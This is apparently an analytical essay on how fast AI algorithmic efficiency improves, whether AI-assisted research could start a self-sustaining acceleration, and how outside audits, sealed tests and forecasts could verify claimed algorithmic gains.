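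| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Time taken | Papers needed, accelerating case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. In the slowing case, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes longer. In the accelerating case, it takes 1.5 times as many papers, so the same growth in researchers makes each doubling faster than the last. If that pattern never changed, the doubling times would add up to eight months, and efficiency would then be infinite. Real progress would eventually slow because any given hardware has physical limits.

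### The return to research

Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. To double software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Twice as many AI researchers are then available, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so a first doubling of 30 days would lead to later ones of 41, 55 and 74 days. If r is 3, each takes 0.63 times as long, and the later ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

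Even in the slowing case, progress can be fast at first. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress became much slower.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from Epoch AI's studies of past research, which mostly used the number of researchers to measure effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
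| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that test logical conditions | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1 but very uncertain, with the range for image recognition running from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also expect r to be higher once they allow for improvements made after pretraining and for new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture, each of which might double it. Their best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

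Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. They divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. The 28% is Sherry and Thompson's figure for problems with a billion items. Their figures for a million and a thousand items, 15% and 6%, would make r about 2 and 0.9, so the choice of problem size decides whether research appears to sustain its own growth. Eth and Davidson advise treating their estimate with great caution.

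The record outside AI is less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This means progress would slow unless AI kept adding to the research workforce. It doesn't by itself mean that r is below 1, since effort also has to grow when r is 2.

### Experiments, training time and the supply of ideas

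Counting researchers leaves out the computers they use. Ideas for better training methods often fail, and researchers can only find out by running them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and similar work. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays fixed, more of them have to share the same machines.

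That could reverse the result. Suppose research output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, because compute for experiments is fixed. In the accelerating case above, two researchers would then write 1.41 papers a month and four would write 2. The three doublings would take 2, 2.1 and 2.25 months, so progress would slow even though ideas were no harder to find than in the original case.

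The estimates of r have the same weakness. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the fields that Epoch AI studied, so part of the progress credited to people may have come from bigger experiments. If the number of chips were fixed, r could be lower than estimated.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests, which restores the case for acceleration. Their argument would work well for improvements that help models of every size equally, but less well for ones like the Chinchilla correction, which saved almost no compute in small runs, because researchers would still have to test those at large scale.

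Economists have tried to measure how far researchers can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute, but acknowledge that this would be expensive.

Training time is a separate obstacle. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, all the doublings together would take 81 days, less than a single 90-day training run. Any improvement that needed a new full-size model would have to wait for such a run to finish. Researchers could use their gains to shorten the runs, so that after two doublings the same model would take about 22 days to train, but they couldn't also use those gains to train a stronger model. Improvements to how developers run an existing model would avoid the wait.

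The best direct evidence on whether AI systems run short of ideas comes from the NanoGPT race. In a METR experiment reported by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training run. Based on interviews with contestants, human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. More copies of the same agent would probably have found little more. These results came from one run on one small model, and a more capable agent might continue for longer.

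AI might also speed up only some kinds of research. It does best where a program can check the result quickly, as with making code run faster, but optimizing code brings no further gain once the chips are fully used. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, estimated whether AI was already helping research enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

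r × u × c > 1

Here r is again the return to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the ECI, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.72. They set r to 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set c to 6.5, based on the relationship between models' scores and training compute. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

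To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no net help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the same multiple Anthropic's staff had estimated for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would raise a model's score by about 4.5 points, which on these figures would multiply research effort by about 1.5, less than the required doubling.

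So the loop was too weak to sustain itself, even assuming a fourfold gain, which the economists thought was very likely too high. They call the calculation very rough, and 9% would be enough if r were 1.7 or more. The value of c could also be too high for someone with a fixed number of chips. It assumes that better algorithms help exactly as much as more compute, but some of the largest gains have depended on scale.

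METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. This is evidence that the loop has become stronger, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. An acceleration sustains itself only if it would continue with the same number of people and chips, and Anthropic was not holding these fixed. Companies have also been giving AI agents much more computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such an increase can speed up research once without making each later improvement come faster.

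The size of METR's estimate fits the economists' calculation quite well. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, research work would have to be about four times as fast to produce AI's share of the acceleration, and a fourfold gain gave 9% per point. The 12-fold gain that some Anthropic employees reported would give about 15.5% per point over the same 16 points, almost exactly at the threshold. But Anthropic's best internal model presumably scored higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the gain per point, and METR gave the poll very little weight.

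An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain in research had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR's finding makes that more plausible than it was in September. To know whether the acceleration has begun, someone would have to measure how much each new model adds to research, after accounting for staff and compute.

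Knowing that the feedback loop is strong would let us predict how quickly a company will find better algorithms, but not what they will be. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating case, the first doubling still takes two months, and until then the company's chips can do no more than they could before.

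## What evidence would show that an algorithm is in hand

A laboratory that announces a doubling in what its chips can do may be wrong because its researchers set up the old method badly, gave the new run more compute, timed only one step or tested only small models. Six tests catch most of these mistakes, and an algorithm that passes all six should count as in hand.

### Six tests and the errors they catch

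The evidence should include a comparison with *a stated and properly tuned baseline*. Optimisers are the clearest example of what goes wrong without one. In 2019 the developers of the optimiser LAMB claimed that it beat Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, at pretraining BERT in batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that when other researchers tuned Adam separately for each of BERT's two pretraining phases, it reached a loss of 1.277 with batches of 32,768, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

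*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of AdamW settings that a fair comparison should tune, from the learning rate to the numerical precision. It also recommends giving both optimisers comparable tuning budgets. One reason is that a method tried more times has more chances of a lucky result. Suppose runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the final loss. The best of 100 runs will then be about 0.025 below the average, and the best of five about 0.012. If a difference of 0.05 is worth a doubling of speed, as the Sophia team estimated, a researcher who tried the new method 100 times and the old one five times would see a speed-up of about 1.2 times from luck alone.

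A baseline that many people have already improved is harder to beat by accident. Similarly, METR (2026) argues that testing AI agents on problems people have already optimised extensively, such as the NanoGPT race, gives better evidence of real-world usefulness.

A test of a new algorithm should compare it with the old one on the same hardware and for the same result. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute each model on its loss curve took, so a larger training run could be mistaken for a better algorithm. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* avoided this problem by measuring how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. It relied mainly on public re-implementations.

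The claimant also has to specify the result being compared, because the compute saving can depend on it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reduce the removable part of the loss to 3.4, but 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Both training runs in a comparison should be complete, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers often changes during training. The result also has to represent something useful, and it is doubtful whether the result of Brunborg's 6.7-second run does.

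One piece of evidence would be a timing of the whole job, because speeding up one part may speed up the whole by much less. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of one piece of training code did not make the company's progress 52 times as fast. Timing the whole job also guards against multiplying gains that researchers measured separately. In the MIT experiments, multiplying them would have given a gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, when the total gain was 7.9 times.

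The evidence should show that the gain holds at the scale claimed. The MIT team writes the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old one with C. A claimed doubling therefore means that f(C) is 2 at a particular C. The scale matters because the best optimisers lost most of their advantage as models grew, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased. Tests at several small sizes can show how the gain changes with scale, but that trend may not continue in larger models, so somebody still has to run the method at or near the claimed scale.

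*Repetition by someone without a stake* catches random noise, wishful measurement and flaws that the original team would reproduce every time it reran its own code. The unshuffled training text that made Sophia look better than it was is one such flaw. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to speed up the training run in METR's experiment with AI agents on the NanoGPT race, but careful verification showed that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

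Published code makes experiments much easier to repeat. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared 11 optimisers with extensive tuning and released the training scripts. It found that some optimisers beat AdamW only for certain lengths of training, which a single comparison would not have shown.

Use in a later system is evidence that a new method works, because a developer who pays for a large run with it, and could have kept the old method, has good reason to check. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices is impractical and would have failed this test. Lack of use is weaker evidence against a method, since companies selling mixed-integer solvers ignored good published ideas for some thirty years. Use shows that a method is worth having, but not how large the gain is.

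### Applying the tests to the seven cases

The table applies the tests to one claim from each case. "Hidden" means the developer may have the evidence but has not published it.

| Claim | Tuned baseline | Same hardware and result | Whole job timed | Holds at claimed scale | Independent repeat | Later use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Stockfish on a home computer of the mid-to-late 1990s could match Kasparov | Yes | Yes, by simulation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Passes |
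| Linear programming: about 43,500 times faster on one planning problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that problem | Partly | Yes | Passes for that problem |
| NanoGPT: the September 2026 record made training 1.69 times as fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 124 million parameters | Open to anyone | Not shown | Passes at that size |
| Optimisers: Muon halves training compute | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mixed | Yes | Passes in part |
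| OpenAI: better algorithms caused most of the 2026 fall in loss | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | No | Probably | Cannot be judged from outside |
| Anthropic: better algorithms caused most of its acceleration | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Partly, by METR | Probably | Cannot be judged from outside |
| Brain-like learning: training with a thousandth of the compute | No run | No run | No run | No run | No | No | Not in hand |

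Both older cases are weakest on independent repetition. Hippke's estimate rests partly on speeds others measured on old processors, but the rating comparison was his own. Bixby timed software he had helped develop. Both claims still pass, because the programs exist, customers and players use them, and the remaining doubt is about the exact size of the gain.

The Muon optimiser is in hand but its twofold gain is not, so it passes only in part. Sophia does worse, since two groups that retested it found no significant speed-up. Outsiders cannot judge claims about the methods that Hyperstition reportedly withheld.

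Evidence that Anthropic had a powerful method might not show that the method was new. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have started large-scale RL for reasoning later. The similar size and shape of the two changes make this explanation plausible but don't establish it, and it conflicts with METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic caught up with a kind of training that a competitor had used since 2024, so its acceleration would be poor evidence that it has an algorithm nobody else has.

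### Who has to supply the evidence

Whoever claims that a method exists should demonstrate it by running it, because a doubter could prove that it doesn't exist only by searching every laboratory's code. A run costs cents for a NanoGPT record and could cost millions of dollars for a commercial model, though a developer can start with small models and pay for the full-size comparison only if the gain persists as the models get larger.

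Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly argues that AI companies should support claims of faster research by either writing up their modelling, even informally, or having third parties review it privately. It also calls the evidence on how much Claude Mythos had sped up research "extremely limited".

An argument is enough to support the claim that somebody could find a better algorithm. It would be unreasonable to reject Byrnes's argument that a working model of the cortex may be possible just because he hasn't built one. But his argument doesn't show that anyone has such an algorithm. A laboratory cannot train anything with an algorithm that might exist, and a forecaster cannot multiply the capacity of today's chips by its supposed gain. People sometimes defend the modest claim that large gains are possible, then rely on the stronger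 claim that the chips we have are already enough.

The burden of proof determines what to believe, but not always what to prepare for. If the consequences would be serious, a government may reasonably plan for a secret algorithm that it thinks has only a 10% chance of existing, but it should still record that chance as 10%.

### When secrecy explains the missing evidence

How much silence counts against a claim that someone has a better algorithm depends on how likely they would have been to announce it. A company competing to build the best model would probably hide a valuable algorithm, so a lack of public evidence shows very little about whether it has one. Academic researchers usually want to publish a method that halves training compute, so a long silence from them would suggest that they haven't found one.

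Anthropic's loss curve is a small example of evidence that existed out of public view. After OpenAI published its losses, Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic. thezvi suggested that Anthropic was silent because US securities law restricted what it could safely publish until 14 December, soon after its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic published a curve on 4 December. Its silence in the weeks before that was no reason to think that it had no such measurements, or that they were unimpressive.

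A company with a much better algorithm might keep it secret, so silence is only weak evidence that no such algorithm exists. Nor does silence suggest that a company has one, since a company without one would be silent too. It is reasonable to stay close to one's earlier estimate and look for evidence that a company could give without revealing the method.

### What could stand in for publication

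In a sealed test, an outside reviewer runs the old and new methods inside the company and publishes only the comparison. The company and the reviewer would agree beforehand on the baseline, the target and several model sizes. The reviewer might report that at 1e25 FLOP the new method reached the same loss with 45% of the compute. It would be of some value to competitors to learn that a gain of this size was possible, but they wouldn't learn where to look for it.

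METR already does several of the things that such a test would need. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. At the front of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR states that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR could not say the same about its review of Anthropic's acceleration. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. METR's staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025).

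A company could also register a prediction with a reviewer before a training run. It would state the compute it planned to use, the loss it expected from the new method, and the loss predicted by the old method's scaling law. If the finished model matched the expected loss and clearly beat the old method's predicted loss, the company would have good evidence that it understood its method and had not picked a flattering comparison afterwards. The prediction has to specify the compute, because otherwise the company could reach the expected loss by using more.

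Most public predictions are much looser than this. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what capabilities the next fall in loss will bring, so almost any impressive result could seem to confirm his forecast. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast was more specific. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that he expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was well above that range, so his forecast was probably too low. However, it concerned the pace of progress, not any one algorithm.

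The third substitute is an audited record of compute. An auditor could check the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilisation against job logs and electricity use, and publish a total for each model. This would be closer to a measurement than Anthropic's own statement about training runs below 1e26 FLOP. The record should include the compute used to train any larger model that the company distilled into a smaller one. IT之家 reports that Kaplan favours placing outside auditors inside AI companies, though as one of several safety measures and not mainly to verify algorithms.

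Compute records can rule out a larger run as the cause of an improvement, but separating the effect of algorithms from that of data requires a comparison on the same dataset, like the one Patel and Han made with public recipes.

Written assurances take less work than tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered a fixed list of questions about the model and its testing, and *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. A company could similarly state that it had tuned its baseline and had not changed the data. This is weaker evidence than a test because the reviewer must trust the company, but a direct answer leaves less room for a misleading omission.

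Staff surveys are weak evidence. When Anthropic used one to support its February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its earlier finding that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

### How much each result should change a reader's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests combine. A laboratory claims that its new optimiser doubles training efficiency at commercial scale. Most such claims have not held up, so a reader starts by giving this one a 5% chance of holding up.

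The laboratory then reports a success on a small model. Suppose this would happen 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, because a weak baseline or a gain that shrinks with scale can also produce a small-scale success. An independent group later repeats the gain at large scale, which would happen 80% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false. The calculation is easiest to follow if we imagine 10,000 such claims.

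| Evidence so far | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Success on a small model | 450 | 2,850 | 14% |
| Independent repeat at large scale | 360 | 143 | 72% |

The small-scale success triples the odds that the claim is true, but the claim is still probably false. The independent repeat multiplies the odds by 16, because it would rarely succeed if the claim were false. To judge a new method, a reader should therefore first ask how often the same evidence would appear if the claim were false.

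Better testing makes false claims less likely to succeed. If the researchers had tuned the baseline so carefully that a false claim would succeed on a small model only 10% of the time, the same success would raise the estimate from 5% to 32% instead of 14%.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose the second group had used the laboratory's code and data, so any flaw in the first experiment would probably reappear. A false claim that had passed the first test might then pass the second 60% of the time. The repeat would raise the estimate only from 14% to 17%, even though it used a much larger model.

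By the same calculation, silence is weak evidence against a doubling. If a company with a real doubling would publish no details 95% of the time, and a company without one would never publish any, silence lowers a 5% estimate to about 4.8%. A failed test is stronger evidence. If the independent group had found no doubling at large scale, the estimate would have fallen from 14% to about 3%, below where it began.

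## How to weigh possible future gains against the record

Forecasters predicting what today's chips will do in one year or five have to allow for methods that developers haven't adopted and discoveries that nobody has made. AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters who put numbers on these outcomes can easily count the same improvement twice, but they are less likely to if they estimate three sources of progress separately.

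### A forecast in three parts

The starting point is the measured yearly gain in efficiency over a stated period and against a stated baseline. The examples below use a threefold gain per year, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 2.7.

The forecaster then considers methods that exist but are not yet in use. Developers adopt some of these every year, so the trend already includes their usual contribution. If training efficiency triples each year, an optimiser that makes training 1.2 times as efficient supplies about two months of ordinary progress. Knowing about it gives the forecaster more reason to expect the trend to continue, but little reason to expect progress faster than the trend.

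The forecast should rise above the trend only if the stock of unused methods is larger than usual. Suppose the unused methods at the start of a typical year would together double efficiency, but this year's would quadruple it. That is twice the usual gain, so the forecast doubles from the trend of 3 times to 6 times. Multiplying the trend by the full 4 would give 12, which counts the usual adoption twice. The CPLEX release of 1998 drew on a large backlog of unused methods.

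The last part covers gains that nobody has found yet. It needs a probability and a size, and should include only discoveries larger or more frequent than those in the period the trend covers.

### Counting the transformer twice

The MIT team's estimate for 2012 to 2023 shows how large the error can become. The total gain was a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and everything else accounted for a factor of about 9.5, or 1.2 per year.

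A forecaster can extend the full trend of 2.1 times a year, or use 1.2 times a year and add a discovery as large as the transformer, a gain of 352 times, about once every 11 years. Both methods give roughly 3,360 times over the next 11 years. Adding the discovery to the full trend would count a gain of that size twice, because the trend already includes the transformer, and would give 3,360 × 352, or almost 1.2 million times.

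Whether to allow separately for future discoveries depends on when the measurement began. Patel and Han's figure of 1.9 times a year starts in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a forecaster who uses it should add an allowance for another discovery like the transformer. The size of that allowance is very uncertain. If such discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, seeing one in 11 years is consistent with a true rate of anything from one every two years to one in more than 400 years (a 95% interval). The factor of 352 depended on much larger training runs, so the owner of a fixed number of chips should expect less from a similar discovery.

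Forecasts of automated research can contain the same mistake. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and AI assistance has doubled the pace, so that efficiency now grows 9-fold a year. A forecaster who starts from the recent 9-fold rate and doubles the pace again to account for AI gets 81-fold a year. That would be right only if AI assistance were about to double the pace a second time.

### Median and mean

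Suppose that efficiency grows 3-fold a year and that each year also brings a 3% chance of a further tenfold step. Both numbers are invented. After one year the gain is 3-fold with 97% probability and 30-fold with 3% probability. The median is 3, and the mean is

0.97 × 3 + 0.03 × 30 = 3.81

The two figures move apart over time, assuming that the chance in each year is independent of the others.

| Period | Chance of at least one step | Median gain | Mean gain |
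|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 3× | 3.8× |
| 5 years | 14% | 243× | About 800× |
| 10 years | 26% | About 59,000× | About 640,000× |

The mean includes a possible step from the start, whereas the median would not include one until the 23rd year. This makes the mean very sensitive to guesses about unlikely events, so two forecasters who agree on every past measurement can publish very different means. For example, if the possible step were a thousandfold gain with a yearly chance of 0.3%, the median after one year would still be 3, but the mean would be about 12.

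The median is usually the better figure for predicting next year's models or deciding how many chips to order, because the outcome will probably be close to it. The mean suits decisions whose payoff rises in proportion to efficiency. For example, an investor might use it to value a cluster by the number of model copies it could run, if the efficiency gain applied to running models and the price of each copy didn't fall.

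Capability rises much more slowly than efficiency, so the mean efficiency gain overstates the expected capability gain. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 index points for each 2.72-fold gain in efficiency, a 3-fold gain adds 7.1 points and a 30-fold gain adds 22.1. The mean capability gain is 7.6 points, only half a point above the median.

Neither figure is enough for someone guarding against a rare but serious outcome. Suppose a regulator requires reviews of training runs above a certain amount of compute, and lowers the threshold each year in line with the median forecast. After five years, there would be a 14% chance that the threshold was at least ten times too high to catch the models it was meant for. The regulator needs to know that probability and its consequences, which can't be seen from an average.

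### How often technologies jump

One possible basis for the 3% in that example is the history of other technologies, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined for sudden jumps. The researchers collected past records for a technology, extended the earlier trend, and calculated how many years of ordinary progress each new record represented. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, equal to over 130 years of progress at the old rate.

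The team called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was so clear that the new point fell well outside it. Across 38 trends in about 21 areas, ten events produced large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and these jumps supplied 14% of its total progress.

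The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The results also depend on how they extended each trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if earlier ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that was already accelerating.

The kind of measure mattered too. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Six is a small sample, but the difference suggests that useful performance may jump less often than isolated features do. A record time for reaching one loss on one dataset is closer to an isolated feature than to useful performance.

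Nuño Sempere wanted a less selective sample, so in *A prior for technological discontinuities* he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 12 had seen a big jump. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which he rounded up to roughly 10% of technologies. For technologies that ever jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1% a year. For AI, he raised these figures to a 30% chance of ever jumping and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, or 0.6% a year overall. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment. His judgements may also have been generous. A commenter from the AI Impacts project noted that of the eight technologies in both investigations, Sempere had listed seven as plausibly having big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

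These rates are a poor guide to a tenfold gain in AI efficiency, because both investigations looked for much rarer events. When efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress, and the thousandfold saving that Byrnes hopes for from brain-like learning equals 6.3. AI Impacts ignored any jump of less than ten years' progress, and ten years at this pace would be a gain of about 59,000 times. A step that would transform the field could therefore be too small to appear in the study. The 3% chance could be too high or too low, and we couldn't tell which from a base rate of 0.1% for century-sized jumps.

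Cases closer to AI are slightly more informative. The largest single step among the established NanoGPT records was 1.69-fold, and most were under 2%. CPLEX gained more than tenfold at once, from a known backlog. So the efficiency of a whole task sometimes improves tenfold in one step, but this seems uncommon where many people have already been working on the problem.

### How forecasters have done

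Recent AI forecasts have contained large errors in both directions, sometimes made by the same person. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant that by August AI systems could complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this had not happened. The length of task that models could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

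In 2026 he erred the other way. Thezvi reports that he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. The size of his error is unclear, however, because METR's estimate varies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the reviewers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other laboratories' models. If the forecast was about the whole industry, it was only slightly too low.

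Other forecasters were also surprised. In mid-January, a METR researcher made predictions for all of 2026, and a month later she found those on software engineering much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI assistance was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

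That team belongs to the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. The scenario's accuracy so far depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete in real work. He compares it with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company, which show that the length of tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

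Both findings can be right, because they concern different companies and AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks under supervision. Naam's comparison is a reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of ordinary work, since benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. But four months is a short period, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

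Some predictions cannot be checked yet. In a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, respondents estimated that the tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. That forecast implies slower growth than they reported for the previous year, since another year at the same rate would bring the factor to about 3.1.

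All these forecasts concern capability, productivity or the overall pace of research. Compute, data and spending also affect these outcomes, so the forecasts test a forecaster's view of algorithms only indirectly. Even METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute about the chance of rapid acceleration, defined progress by what an imagined panel of experts would conclude about the relative economic value of different models. This is sensible for overall progress, but it cannot separate gains due to better algorithms from those due to more spending.

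The NanoGPT race allows a more direct test, since the hardware and target are fixed. The record fell from 214 seconds in January 2025 to 86 seconds in March 2026. Extending that rate for another six months would have given a forecast of about 58 seconds for September. The actual record that month was 67.6 seconds, 16% above the forecast, until Hyperstition's entry cut it to 39.9 seconds. The forecast was then 46% too high. This is a reconstruction after the fact and covers one small model, but it shows that a single discovery can turn a forecast from too optimistic to too pessimistic.

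### Trusting the trend or the mechanism

Forecasters disagree about when an argument justifies departing from a trend. Those who prefer trends point out that a trend already reflects many obstacles and discoveries that nobody could have listed in advance. AI Impacts similarly starts from the low base rate of jumps, then considers arguments that human-level AI would be an exception.

A recent acceleration can also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that models improved unusually fast in 2025 because developers were rapidly increasing the compute used for RL to about the level used for pretraining. They could do that only once. If the effect then stopped, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year without making it permanently steeper.

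Even a forecast that extends the past trend depends on which curve is fitted to it. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures of capability, used them to predict later results, and repeated the test as more data came in. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. The data therefore could not distinguish whether progress sped up once and then held steady or keeps accelerating, and these two possibilities lead to very different forecasts a few years out.

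People who forecast a departure from the trend can point to cases where a known mechanism made a jump predictable. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 flew at 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone watching both trends in the 1950s could have forecast that the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets had the range, which a forecaster looking only at past crossings would have missed.

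In the proposed mechanism for automated research, better AI does more research and so produces better AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into stages that researchers can check separately: how much research labour a higher capability score adds, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much that effort raises the next score. Davidson updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards the loop then accelerating on a fixed amount of compute.

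That Anthropic's acceleration has lasted counts in favour of the loop. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has continued. It has lasted about a year, which is long enough to weaken those explanations, though a series of ordinary breakthroughs could still produce the same trend. The start of the acceleration is poor evidence for the loop. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the identifiable gains behind Claude Mythos Preview came from human research, without significant help from AI.

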